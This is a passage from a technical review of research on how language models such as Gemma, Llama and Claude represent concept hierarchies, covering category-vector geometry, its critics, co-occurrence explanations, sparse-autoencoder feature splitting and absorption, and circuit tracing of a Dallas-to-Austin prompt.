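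Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a scale on which concepts that can vary freely of each other come out at right angles. Male versus female and English versus French are such concepts, because a text can combine them in any way. They tested the idea on Llama 2 and showed how to estimate the scale from the unembedding vectors. The estimate uses a standard operation called whitening:

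g(t) = C^(−1/2) (u_t − ū)

Here u_t is the unembedding vector of token t, ū is the average of these vectors over the whole vocabulary, and C is their covariance matrix, which measures how widely they spread in each direction. After whitening, the vectors spread equally in all directions.

Whitening doesn't change the model's predictions as long as one also multiplies the activation h by C^(1/2) to compensate. The score for token t then becomes (u_t − ū) · h, which is the old score minus ū · h. That term is the same for every token, so it cancels out when the model turns scores into probabilities.

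### From words to a category vector

Park and colleagues treat a category as a list of tokens. The list for "bird" contains every word that WordNet places under bird. One category is below another if all of its words are also on the other's list.

A vector v_animal represents the category "animal" if adding it to the activation makes animal words more probable as a group without changing anything else, such as how probable bird words are relative to mammal words. If it raised the probability of mammal words more than bird words, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

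This requirement is strict. The vector must have the same product with "dog" as with "cat", because otherwise adding it would make one of them more probable relative to the other. Park and colleagues prove that, with a suitable choice of origin, the product is the same for all animal words and zero for all other words. They then set the vector's length so that

v_animal · g(t) = |v_animal|² for every animal word t

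v_animal · g(t) = 0 for every other word

A made-up example with three numbers per vector satisfies these conditions:

| Category or word | Vector |
|---|---|
| animal | (2, 0, 0) |
| bird | (2, 1, 0) |
| mammal | (2, 0, 1) |
| "robin" | (2, 1, −4) |
| "dog" | (2, −4, 1) |

The animal vector has a product of 4 with both "robin" and "dog", so adding it raises both scores equally. The bird vector has a product of 5 with "robin" and 0 with "dog".

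The step from animal to bird is (2, 1, 0) − (2, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that this must happen for any category and its parent, if vectors with the required properties exist:

v_animal · (v_bird − v_animal) = 0

The bird vector is therefore the animal vector plus another vector at right angles to it. Bird and mammal share the animal part, so they should be similar, and in the example their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. The difference between them, (0, 1, −1), is also at right angles to the animal vector.

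The relation is not symmetric, because starting from bird gives v_bird · (v_animal − v_bird) = −1 instead of 0. Vectors of this kind would therefore also show which category is more general, as the ordering reading of "has hierarchical concepts" requires.

### The results for 957 categories

No trained model will meet these conditions exactly, so Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from its words. If m is the average of their whitened vectors and S their covariance matrix, the estimate is

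v = (d · m) d, where d is S⁻¹m scaled to length 1

Along the direction d, the category's words lie far from the centre of the vocabulary but close to each other. Park and colleagues kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories in WordNet that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms.

Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and tested it on the other 30 per cent. As with probes, testing on held-out words is important because a vector in 2,048 dimensions can fit a short list of training words that have nothing in common. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, held-out members of noun categories averaged near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the tokens, so that "owl" might get the vector for "invoice", the held-out members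 also fell to about 0.

They also calculated how adding the vector for a contrast between two parent categories changes the model's scores. The table shows the average change in the score difference between two words, one from each side, with the standard deviation.

| Contrast added | Effect on that contrast | Contrast one or more levels below | Effect on the lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
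| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while the odds of a mammal word against a reptile word barely change on average. They vary more for individual word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.22, or a factor of about 3.4. Although Park and colleagues call this an intervention, the change depends only on the unembedding vectors and would be the same after any text. The result confirms that the vectors have the predicted geometry but doesn't show that the model moves its activations along these directions when it writes about animals.

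The remaining two predictions concern the category vectors. Their cosines followed the distances in WordNet, so categories with the same parent had similar vectors. The cosine between a parent's vector and the vector from the parent to its child was close to zero across the noun hierarchy. The results for Llama 3 8B were largely the same.

### Right angles are cheap in 2,048 dimensions

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these right angles are a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimensionality. If one draws two vectors at random in n dimensions, their cosine is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of

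1/√n = 1/√2048 ≈ 0.022

Almost any two unrelated vectors in Gemma 2B would therefore be nearly at right angles. Whitening brings the vocabulary vectors even closer to right angles, because it removes the directions that many of them share.

The critics ran the original code on categories that should not have this geometry. They used a list of emotions, in which joy came out at right angles to sadness instead of opposite to it. They also made up five categories of about 100 unrelated things each, and finally replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with untrained random ones. The plots looked much the same in all three tests.

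The result for joy and sadness is the least damaging of these. Many sentences about feelings make both words more probable, so a model need not represent them as opposites. The results for the nonsense categories and the random vectors are harder to dismiss, because these contain no hierarchy that a model could have learned.

But the figure of 0.022 does not explain the result for parents and children. If the vectors for bird and animal were random and equally long, the step from animal to bird, v_bird − v_animal, would have a cosine of about −1/√2, or −0.71, with the animal vector, because the step subtracts that vector. For the cosine to be 0, the bird vector must contain the whole animal vector.

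This can happen without any meaning if the two categories share words. The post gives an example with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are all at right angles. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is also a "lant", a made-up kind of blegg. If all six vectors have length 1 and a category's vector is the average of its members,

v_blegg · v_lant = (a + b + c)/3 · a = 1/3

v_blegg · v_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 · (a + b + c)/3 = 3/9 = 1/3

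so v_blegg · (v_lant − v_blegg) = 0. (The post adds up the members instead of averaging them, which would give 1 − 3 = −2, but the argument works with averages.) Any nested lists of words would pass this test, whatever the words were.

The critics also object to the claim that a set of categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile forms a solid shape with one corner per category. Such shapes are not evidence of a hierarchy, because random categories form them too. A random point in 2,048 dimensions almost never falls inside the shape that a few other points span.

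### What the shuffled controls can answer

The 2025 conference version of Park and colleagues' paper includes three controls for the finding that parent and child vectors are at right angles. One replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine is then far from zero, which they take as a sign that the result is not just a by-product of high dimensions. But unrelated vectors would give a cosine far from zero anyway, for the reason above, so this control can't rule out an effect of shared words.

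Shuffling the vectors among the tokens is a better control, because it keeps the word lists but breaks the link between each vector and its word's meaning. With complete lists, the shuffled vectors gave right angles just as the real ones did, so the critics were correct on this test.

Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70 per cent of the words for each category, so that the parent's list no longer included all of the child's. The real vectors still gave a cosine near 0, but the shuffled ones gave about −0.2. A simple calculation shows where a value like this comes from. Suppose again that all word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, that the parent has N words and the child n, and that a category's vector is the average of the words drawn for it. The two samples have 0.49n words in common on average, so

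v_parent · v_child ≈ 0.49n / (0.7N × 0.7n) = 1/N

|v_parent|² = 1/(0.7N) ≈ 1.43/N

The dot product of the parent vector and the step to the child is about −0.43/N. The cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many. Overlapping lists of unrelated words would therefore give roughly the shuffled result. Real animal words have much in common, so two different samples of them give nearly the same vector, and the cosine stays near zero.

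The similarity between sibling categories is even better evidence. "Bird" and "mammal" share essentially no words, so overlap can't make their vectors similar. The two were clearly similar with the real word vectors, but almost at right angles after shuffling. Together with the results on held-out words, this shows that Gemma 2B's vectors group words by category at several levels, and that the critics' conclusion is too strong.

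Shuffling destroys every kind of order at once, so it cannot show whether the model developed this geometry specially for categories or whether the geometry follows from simple facts about which words appear together. The controls also do not address WordNet's role. Park and colleagues took the lists of words from WordNet, so their results show that the vectors fit its hierarchy, not that one could work out the hierarchy from the vectors alone.

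### Counting which words appear together

In May 2026, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart offered an explanation in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, which derives a tree-like geometry from counts of word pairs alone. They start with word2vec, which is so simple that one can calculate its word vectors almost directly from the counts.

Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability of finding i and j near each other. If the words were independent, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. Nava and Wyart measure the departure from this by

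M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

The score is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that do so three times as often, and −2 for words that never do. It can't exceed 2. Word2vec fits its vectors so that the product of two words' vectors approximately equals their score M_ij, which means the scores determine the vectors' geometry.

Nava and Wyart took their counts from the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart, after removing words outside their list of nouns, and gave close pairs more weight. They then compared the scores with WordNet and found that pairs with fewer links between them had higher scores on average. The decline is close to exponential:

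f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d)

where d is the number of links. Each further link reduces the average score to about 29 per cent of what it was. The last column of the table converts the score back into how often such a pair appears together, compared with chance.

| Links | Example | Score f(d) | Relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird and bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | bird and animal | 0.572 | 1.8 times |
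| 2 | bird and fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird and plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird and tree | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The score falls with distance even among pairs whose nearest common ancestor is at the same depth, so common ancestry alone does not explain the decline. Individual pairs vary a lot around the averages, since birds and trees, for example, often appear together in texts about forests. In their theory, Nava and Wyart ignore this variation and assume that the score depends only on distance.

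### A tree of seven words

Their example tree has organism at the top, plant and animal below it, flower and tree below plant, and bird and fish below animal. The formula gives a score for each pair of these seven words, and the scores form a seven-by-seven table. The table's eigenvectors are the directions along which the seven word vectors spread out, and each eigenvalue measures how much they spread in the corresponding direction.

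The simplest pattern gives bird the value 1, fish −1 and all other words 0. To apply the table to it, multiply each word's row of scores with the pattern and add up. For bird, the result is

f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

and for fish it is −1.80. Every other word is equally far from bird and fish, so the two contributions cancel and the result is 0. The table has stretched the pattern by 1.80. Flower against tree works in the same way and has the same eigenvalue.

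Another pattern sets all the animals against all the plants. It has 1 for animal, 0.867 for bird and fish, −1 for plant, −0.867 for flower and tree, and 0 for organism. The rows for animal and bird give

animal: 1.967 − 0.166 + 2(0.867)(0.572) − 2(0.867)(0.048) ≈ 2.71

bird: 0.572 − 0.048 + 0.867(1.967 + 0.166) − 2(0.867)(0.014) ≈ 2.35

Since 2.35 is 2.71 × 0.867, the table has stretched this pattern by 2.71. The other rows follow by symmetry. In the same way one can find all seven:

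| Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | No split: all seven words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | Animals against plants |
| 1.80 | Bird against fish |
| 1.80 | Flower against tree |
| 1.73 | General against specific: organism 1, animal and plant 0.07, the other four −0.48 |
| 1.20 | Animal against bird and fish, with the signs reversed for plant, flower and tree |
| 1.06 | Animal and plant against the levels above and below |

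The broad split comes before the narrow ones because splits higher in the tree have more words to reinforce them. Considered alone, "animal" and "plant" have a contrast of 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80, the same as "bird" and "fish". The contrast rises to 2.71 because "bird" and "fish" fall on the animal side of the split, while "flower" and "tree" fall on the plant side.

Nava and Wyart prove that for any symmetric tree, if the score is positive and falls with distance, the component with the largest eigenvalue doesn't split the tree. The leading component for a higher split also has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a lower one. The proof doesn't depend on the exact formula for the score. Saxe and colleagues had derived a similar order from tables of properties, but these counts contain no properties.

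Like a distance, the score for a single pair can't show which word is more general, but the scores for the whole tree can, at least in this example. The component with eigenvalue 1.73 gives organism the highest value and the four most specific words the lowest. But its eigenvalue is only slightly below 1.80, and small fluctuations in real counts could easily mix it with the splits between bird and fish and between flower and tree.

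### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

For a test on real vectors, Nava and Wyart removed words that had no single token in Gemma's vocabulary or no clear main meaning. This left 11,735 nouns, each with one WordNet meaning. From the Wikipedia counts, they calculated word2vec-style vectors of 2,048 numbers, to match the length of Gemma 2B's.

In the seven-word example, the main components of both sets of vectors matched the prediction. One component had the same sign for all seven words, the next separated plants from animals, and others made the finer splits. This is weak evidence, because Nava and Wyart chose the tree as an illustration.

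The main test used symmetric 15-word trees in which every word above the bottom level has two children. For each possible top word, such as "organism" or "cognition", Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 of these trees from WordNet. They compared the leading k components of the real vectors with the leading k that the formula predicts. Their measure of overlap is 1 if both sets cover the same directions, and about k/15 if the real components are random. Comparing whole sets avoids the problem that fluctuations can mix components with similar eigenvalues.

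Vectors from both word2vec and Gemma 2B matched the prediction clearly better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. This held for trees under "organism", for the more abstract trees under "cognition", and in the overall distribution across all top words that allowed such trees. The results for Gemma 2B were similar without whitening, so whitening did not produce this coarse-to-fine order. That answers one part of the LessWrong critique, though whitening may still make right angles look more common than they are.

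Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test of parents and children on Gemma 2B and on artificial vectors built from the formula for f alone, again with a separate 70 per cent of the words for each category. The cosines clustered near zero in both cases. In the artificial vectors they were not exactly zero even without noise, whereas Park and colleagues' theory requires exact right angles. Nava and Wyart compared their results only with randomly chosen parents, the weakest of the three controls. The −0.2 that Park and colleagues found for shuffled vectors is a more informative comparison.

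The proof covers methods like word2vec, and only for symmetric trees. WordNet is irregular, but the sampled trees had to be regular to fit the theory. Gemma 2B has been observed to behave the same way, but nobody has yet derived the result for a network that processes whole texts.

### A hierarchy without a mechanism for hierarchy

Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchy in the vectors is real and robust but need not come from any mechanism specific to hierarchy. Both claims seem right. Gemma 2B's vectors separate broad categories and then narrower ones, and held-out words fall where expected from their category. But a method that only counts neighbouring words yields the same kind of order, so finding it in a language model does not prove that the model has done anything more sophisticated.

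Correlations between words are enough to arrange a vocabulary into a tree, so GPT-3 could have a hierarchy even if, as Marcus and Davis claim, it learned only correlations. Its defenders therefore can't treat the tree as evidence that it learned more than correlations.

A hierarchy that comes from word counts can still be useful to the model, because every prediction involves the unembedding vectors. If the last activation moves along the animal direction, all animal words become more probable. The successful interventions on Llama 3.1 8B are better evidence of whether the model makes such moves when they suit the text than the geometry of the word vectors is, because the moves happen in the model's activations.

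The counts come from people's writing. Writers mention birds and animals together partly because they think of birds as animals, so the counts probably reflect some of their categories. Weizenbaum typed ELIZA's eight family words into its script, whereas word2vec can recover much larger groups of words from text that nobody wrote for that purpose.

Fixed vectors also leave out the effect of context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured this effect in 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared a word's activation in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept") with its activation in sentences that emphasise, for example, its category, its typical situations or the feelings it evokes. Each word's activation shifted in its own way, and the most important single direction accounted for only 7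 to 15 per cent of the variation in these shifts. The shifts varied more in direction for abstract words than for concrete ones.

Hu and colleagues also found that different models arrange concepts in similar ways, and they report that co-occurrence statistics cannot fully account for this agreement. The agreement collapsed when they scrambled the context, which suggests that co-occurrence statistics explain less about activations than about fixed word vectors. They did not test is-a relations, so it is still unknown whether the unexplained part of the agreement has anything to do with hierarchy.

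Nobody outside OpenAI can run these tests on GPT-3's vectors, but the co-occurrence argument suggests the tests would probably give a similar result. The argument requires only that related words appear together in the training text and that training picks up the pattern. GPT-3's training text included Wikipedia, the source of Nava and Wyart's counts, and even word2vec, a far simpler model, picks up the pattern. This is a stronger reason to expect a similar result than any resemblance between GPT-3 and Gemma 2B, a later Google model trained on 3 trillion tokens, ten times as many as GPT-3.

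Such vectors would satisfy the grouping reading and, with some reservations about WordNet's part in the tests, the ordering reading. They provide little evidence about use. The bird vector raises the scores of "robin" and "owl" as the next word, but neither study tested whether anything links it to feathers or flying. The vectors provide even less evidence for the general rule, which has to work for a word like "wug" that first appears in a prompt. The model has no learned unembedding vector for "wug", so anything it infers about wugs must come from its activations.

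## Sparse features for general and specific concepts, 2023 to 2026

Probes, linear maps and category vectors can find only the categories a researcher chose in advance, often from WordNet. Another line of research looks for recurring parts in a model's activations. If the activations contain separate parts for "animal" and "bird", this search might find both without anyone supplying a list of birds.

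### Single neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts of a model to examine. In each layer of a GPT model, the MLP step computes several thousand intermediate numbers for every token, each the output of one neuron. GPT-2 XL has about 300,000 neurons. Many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to a mixture of unrelated things rather than to a single concept such as birds. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition is a possible cause. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features.

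In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what each neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to, such as "days of the week". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the descriptions that GPT-4 itself had scored highest. On average, a neuron activated on 64 per cent of the tested words and phrases that fitted its description, and only 50 per cent of those that activated it fitted the description. The "days of the week" neuron did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but was active in another about Philadelphia.

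GPT-4's scores did not reflect these errors because each was based on ten texts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. If a neuron responded to "2000" but not to "2001", the description "the years 2000 and 2001" would still get a perfect score almost every time, because "2001" would rarely appear in five random texts.

Huang and colleagues also copied the values of selected neurons from one prompt into another, for example between prompts asking for the capitals of different countries, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, neurons selected using GPT-4's descriptions changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons did, though they did somewhat better on numbers. Neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words had much stronger effects, but it took hundreds of them, and Huang and colleagues found no task in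 which changing a single neuron was enough.

GPT-2 XL is closely related to GPT-3, so GPT-3's neurons were probably no easier to interpret. Failing to find a "bird" neuron in GPT-3 would therefore be very weak evidence that it had no concept of a bird.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. The version that Bricken and colleagues used approximates each activation x by a sum

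x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1 for one feature, and its non-negative coefficient f measures how active that feature is. The vector b is the same for every activation. The directions form a dictionary, which usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions.

If x̂ is the sum on the right, training adjusts the autoencoder to make

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

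as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could reproduce every activation by using thousands of features at once, and no single feature would need to mean anything. With the penalty, the autoencoder has to describe each activation with a few features. Some later designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, such as an average of 40 per token.

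Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a model with a single layer and 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. According to Anthropic, the features corresponded to cities, people, chemical elements and scientific fields, among many other things, and responded to a thing's name in many languages and to pictures of it. This is good evidence that the model groups very different inputs by what they refer to. However, many of these features stand for individual things, such as San Francisco or the scientist Rosalind Franklin, which are at the bottom of any concept hierarchy.

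A feature's name can be misleading, as GPT-4's descriptions of neurons can. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. Its example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which it says is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. A feature labelled "bird" could likewise respond weakly to many things that are not birds.

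### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes, from 512 features to 131,072, and features appeared to split as the dictionary grew. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three narrower ones. The narrower features fall into families, so a series of dictionaries might seem to show a concept hierarchy, with "animal" in the smallest, "bird" in the next and "owl" in the largest.

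Splitting alone is poor evidence for such a hierarchy, because a method given more groups will divide almost any data more finely. If one sorts randomly scattered points into 10 groups and then into 100, most of the small groups will lie inside one of the large ones. The number of levels would also depend on how many dictionaries the researchers had trained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that Leask and colleagues doubled a dictionary's size and found that only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. The others covered much the same concepts as before but allowed a sparser description.

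The families are not just a by-product of size, though. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when an autoencoder does better to represent a whole family with one feature. Suppose that k members of a family, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together, and that each differs from their shared direction by an amount α. If the penalty is λ for every active feature, separate features cost kλ. A single feature for the shared direction costs only λ but leaves a reconstruction error of kα². The single feature is cheaper when

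λ > α²k / (k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² for a family of two active members and about 1.1α² for a family of ten. The researcher's choice of penalty can therefore affect whether a dictionary contains "fruit" or "apple", even if the model's activations stay the same.

Zhang then compared the directions for parent and child concepts from WordNet families in autoencoders trained on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The gaps between them followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. The correlations were nearly as strong for families held out for a final test (−0.61 and −0.91), and none of 500 random regroupings of the siblings matched the result. The dictionaries therefore do reflect families that exist in the model. The reservation about Park and colleagues' study also applies here, since the families came from WordNet.

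### Why the animal feature falls silent on birds

The sparsity penalty can hide general concepts, which is a larger problem for anyone looking for them. Let p be the direction for "animal" and c the direction for what distinguishes birds from other animals. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other, as in the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed. The activation for a bird is then p + c.

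The most readable dictionary would have one feature for p and one for c. Both would have an activity of 1 for a bird, so the penalty would be 2 (leaving out the factor λ). The dictionary could instead contain a combined feature with direction (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1. This feature would reproduce p + c with an activity of √2, so the penalty would be about 1.41. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so training favours the combined feature, and the animal feature is then inactive for birds.

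The general animal feature remains active for any animal without a combined feature of its own. To someone inspecting the dictionary of features, it would look like a feature for animals with an unexplained exception. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this "feature absorption" because the specific feature has absorbed the direction of the general one.

They prove that even partial absorption reduces the penalty. Suppose the bird feature has taken over a share δ of the animal direction, so that it points along c + δp. For features of length 1, the penalty for a bird is

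(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

| Share absorbed, δ | Activity of animal feature | Activity of bird feature | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Chanin and colleagues' own proof lets the bird feature grow longer as it absorbs more, so their penalty, 2 − δ, falls from 2 to 1. Training moves in small steps, and in both versions each step towards absorption lowers the penalty, so the penalty does not stop training halfway.

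A simulation with four artificial features confirmed the cause. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, as "bird" implies "animal", absorption affected that pair but not the other two. When the strength of the general feature varied slightly, absorption was incomplete. In one example, the general feature had an activity of 0.22 instead of 1.

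If every kind of animal has its own combined feature, the dictionary doesn't need a separate animal feature. Bussmann and colleagues describe the same outcome for punctuation: a large dictionary may have features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation marks in general. Each specific feature still includes the general direction. Failing to find a feature for a general concept is therefore no more reliable evidence that the model lacks the concept than failing to find a neuron for it.

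### Absorption in real models

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in language models because the correct answer is always clear. They trained probes to read a word's first letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and looked for matching features in published dictionaries. One feature was active on most words that begin with S but inactive on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter.

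A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the general feature's, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S. After the researchers removed the S direction from this feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been relying on the absorbed S direction.

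Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds published by others. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one specific feature clearly dominates.

Since a hierarchy caused absorption in the simulation, they suggest that absorption might reveal hierarchies inside a model. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) casts doubt on this. It examined 7,067 absorbing features in 31 autoencoders and found that none was truly subordinate to the feature it replaced. Almost all the pairs merely overlapped. For example, a feature for "s near the start" of a word and one for "st anywhere" both apply to "stasis", but neither concept includes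 the other.

Absorption does not explain every gap in a general feature. For Indonesian verbs with two common prefixes, the general feature missed 327 words that a probe classified correctly, but only 7 of these misses were due to absorption. *A Geometric View* attributes the rest to the model's weak encoding of those first letters. The findings on overlap and on Indonesian verbs both concern spelling, and overlap might be less common among kinds of animals, since every bird is an animal. Even so, absorption alone is not reliable evidence of an is-a relation.

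### Autoencoders with levels

Researchers have since designed autoencoders to separate general features from specific ones. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka autoencoder contains several nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation using only the features it contains. For Gemma 2 2B, they used five dictionaries, the smallest containing the first 2,048 features and the largest containing all 65,536.

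The bird example shows why this helps. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a feature for animals but none for birds. If the animal feature is active on a bird, only c is left over, and the squared error is 1. If it is inactive, no other feature in the smallest dictionary can replace it, and the squared error is |p + c|² = 2. A combined bird feature in a larger dictionary can't reduce that error, so the animal feature has to stay active.

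The table compares the design with a standard autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token in both.

| | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by about 90 per cent, but reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50 per cent longer. Most scores on other tests also held steady or improved as the Matryoshka dictionary grew, while the scores of other designs often got worse.

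A small model trained on children's stories provides an example closer to a concept hierarchy than the spelling example. In a standard dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not respond to "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of about 25,000 features had features for Lily and Sue, as well as one that responded to female names without exception.

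But nesting does not produce is-a links. The features in the smallest dictionary help reconstruct many activations, but the design does not specify which later features belong under which earlier ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that training does not guarantee the same features from one run to the next, or at different levels of sparsity. An animal feature that appeared in only one of several runs would be weak evidence that the model itself has a concept of animals.

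Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, used matching pursuit, an older technique that selects features one at a time. It chooses the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats with the remainder. Suppose the activation for a bird is p + c, where p represents "animal" and c represents what distinguishes birds from other animals. If matching pursuit chooses p first, it selects the next feature to match c. This is slow because each step has to wait for the one before. The selection rule also doesn't prevent absorption by itself. If p and c are perpendicular and all features have length 1, the activation has a product of 1 with p but 1.41 with a feature that combines p and c, so matching pursuit will choose the combined feature first if training has produced one.

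*Tree SAE* (2026) considers both designs partial solutions to splitting and absorption. It also criticises their developers for identifying parent and child features by whether one is active only when the other is. A parent and child must meet this condition, but a feature that is active on nearly every token would also pass as the parent of almost any other feature.

Muchane and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built a hierarchy into the autoencoder. A fairly small dictionary holds general concepts, and each of its features has a separate small dictionary for more specific ones. The autoencoder uses a specific dictionary only when its general feature is active, which saves a great deal of computation. *Digging Deeper* (2026) builds on this design and states explicitly that a specific feature can contribute only while its general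 feature is active. A bird feature in the animal dictionary therefore can't replace an inactive animal feature. Because the designers imposed this rule, the features' adherence to it isn't evidence that the language model organises its concepts in the same way.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) evaluated the existing hierarchical designs and found that their features form meaningful groups, but most of the hierarchies are shallow and feature activity is inconsistent across levels. Besides ordinary absorption, it reports a "soft" form in which both features are active but a stronger child weakens its parent, much like the activity of 0.22 in Chanin and colleagues' simulation.

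The shallow hierarchies probably reflect how autoencoders work more than how language models organise concepts. Sakata and colleagues, for instance, could use linear maps to identify an organism's category at several levels in Llama 3.1 8B. Sparse features have so far added evidence of grouping and some evidence of ordering, but all of it comes from models other than GPT-3.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

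A dictionary shows what information a model's activations contain, but not whether the model uses that information. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*) used sparse features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, answers particular prompts. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model may have first worked out that the state is Texas, or it may simply have learned that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

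Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. It replaces the model's MLPs with a second network that produces roughly the same output from sparse features, here 30 million of them. The researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and group features with related meanings by hand. For the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated others that make the model name a capital. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together led to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

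The resulting diagram describes the replacement network, so they tested it by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | Features for naming a capital weaken, but Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
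| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. In the last test, the prompt still mentioned Dallas and contained nothing about California, yet the model gave California's capital. This is strong evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate concept of the state. The use reading requires this kind of result, which Powell and colleagues' edits to Llama 2 produced only about half the time.

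Lindsey and colleagues intervened forcefully, suppressing a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity instead of zero. They sometimes had to intervene more strongly to replace Texas with a place that was not an American state. They say that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present. The Dallas example therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use an intermediate concept, but not how often it does so.

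The Dallas example does not test property inheritance, because Dallas is part of Texas rather than a kind of Texas. The prompt also spells out both steps by asking about "the state containing Dallas". A test of inheritance would check whether the model uses its concept of birds to complete "An owl is covered in", a prompt that does not mention birds. A comparable experiment would replace the bird features with fish features and check whether "feathers" became "scales" while "grows", which is true of both, stayed the same.

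Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024, more than four years after GPT-3. Its circuit makes it somewhat more plausible that GPT-3 also used intermediate concepts, but GPT-3 could have given the same answer through the shortcut alone.
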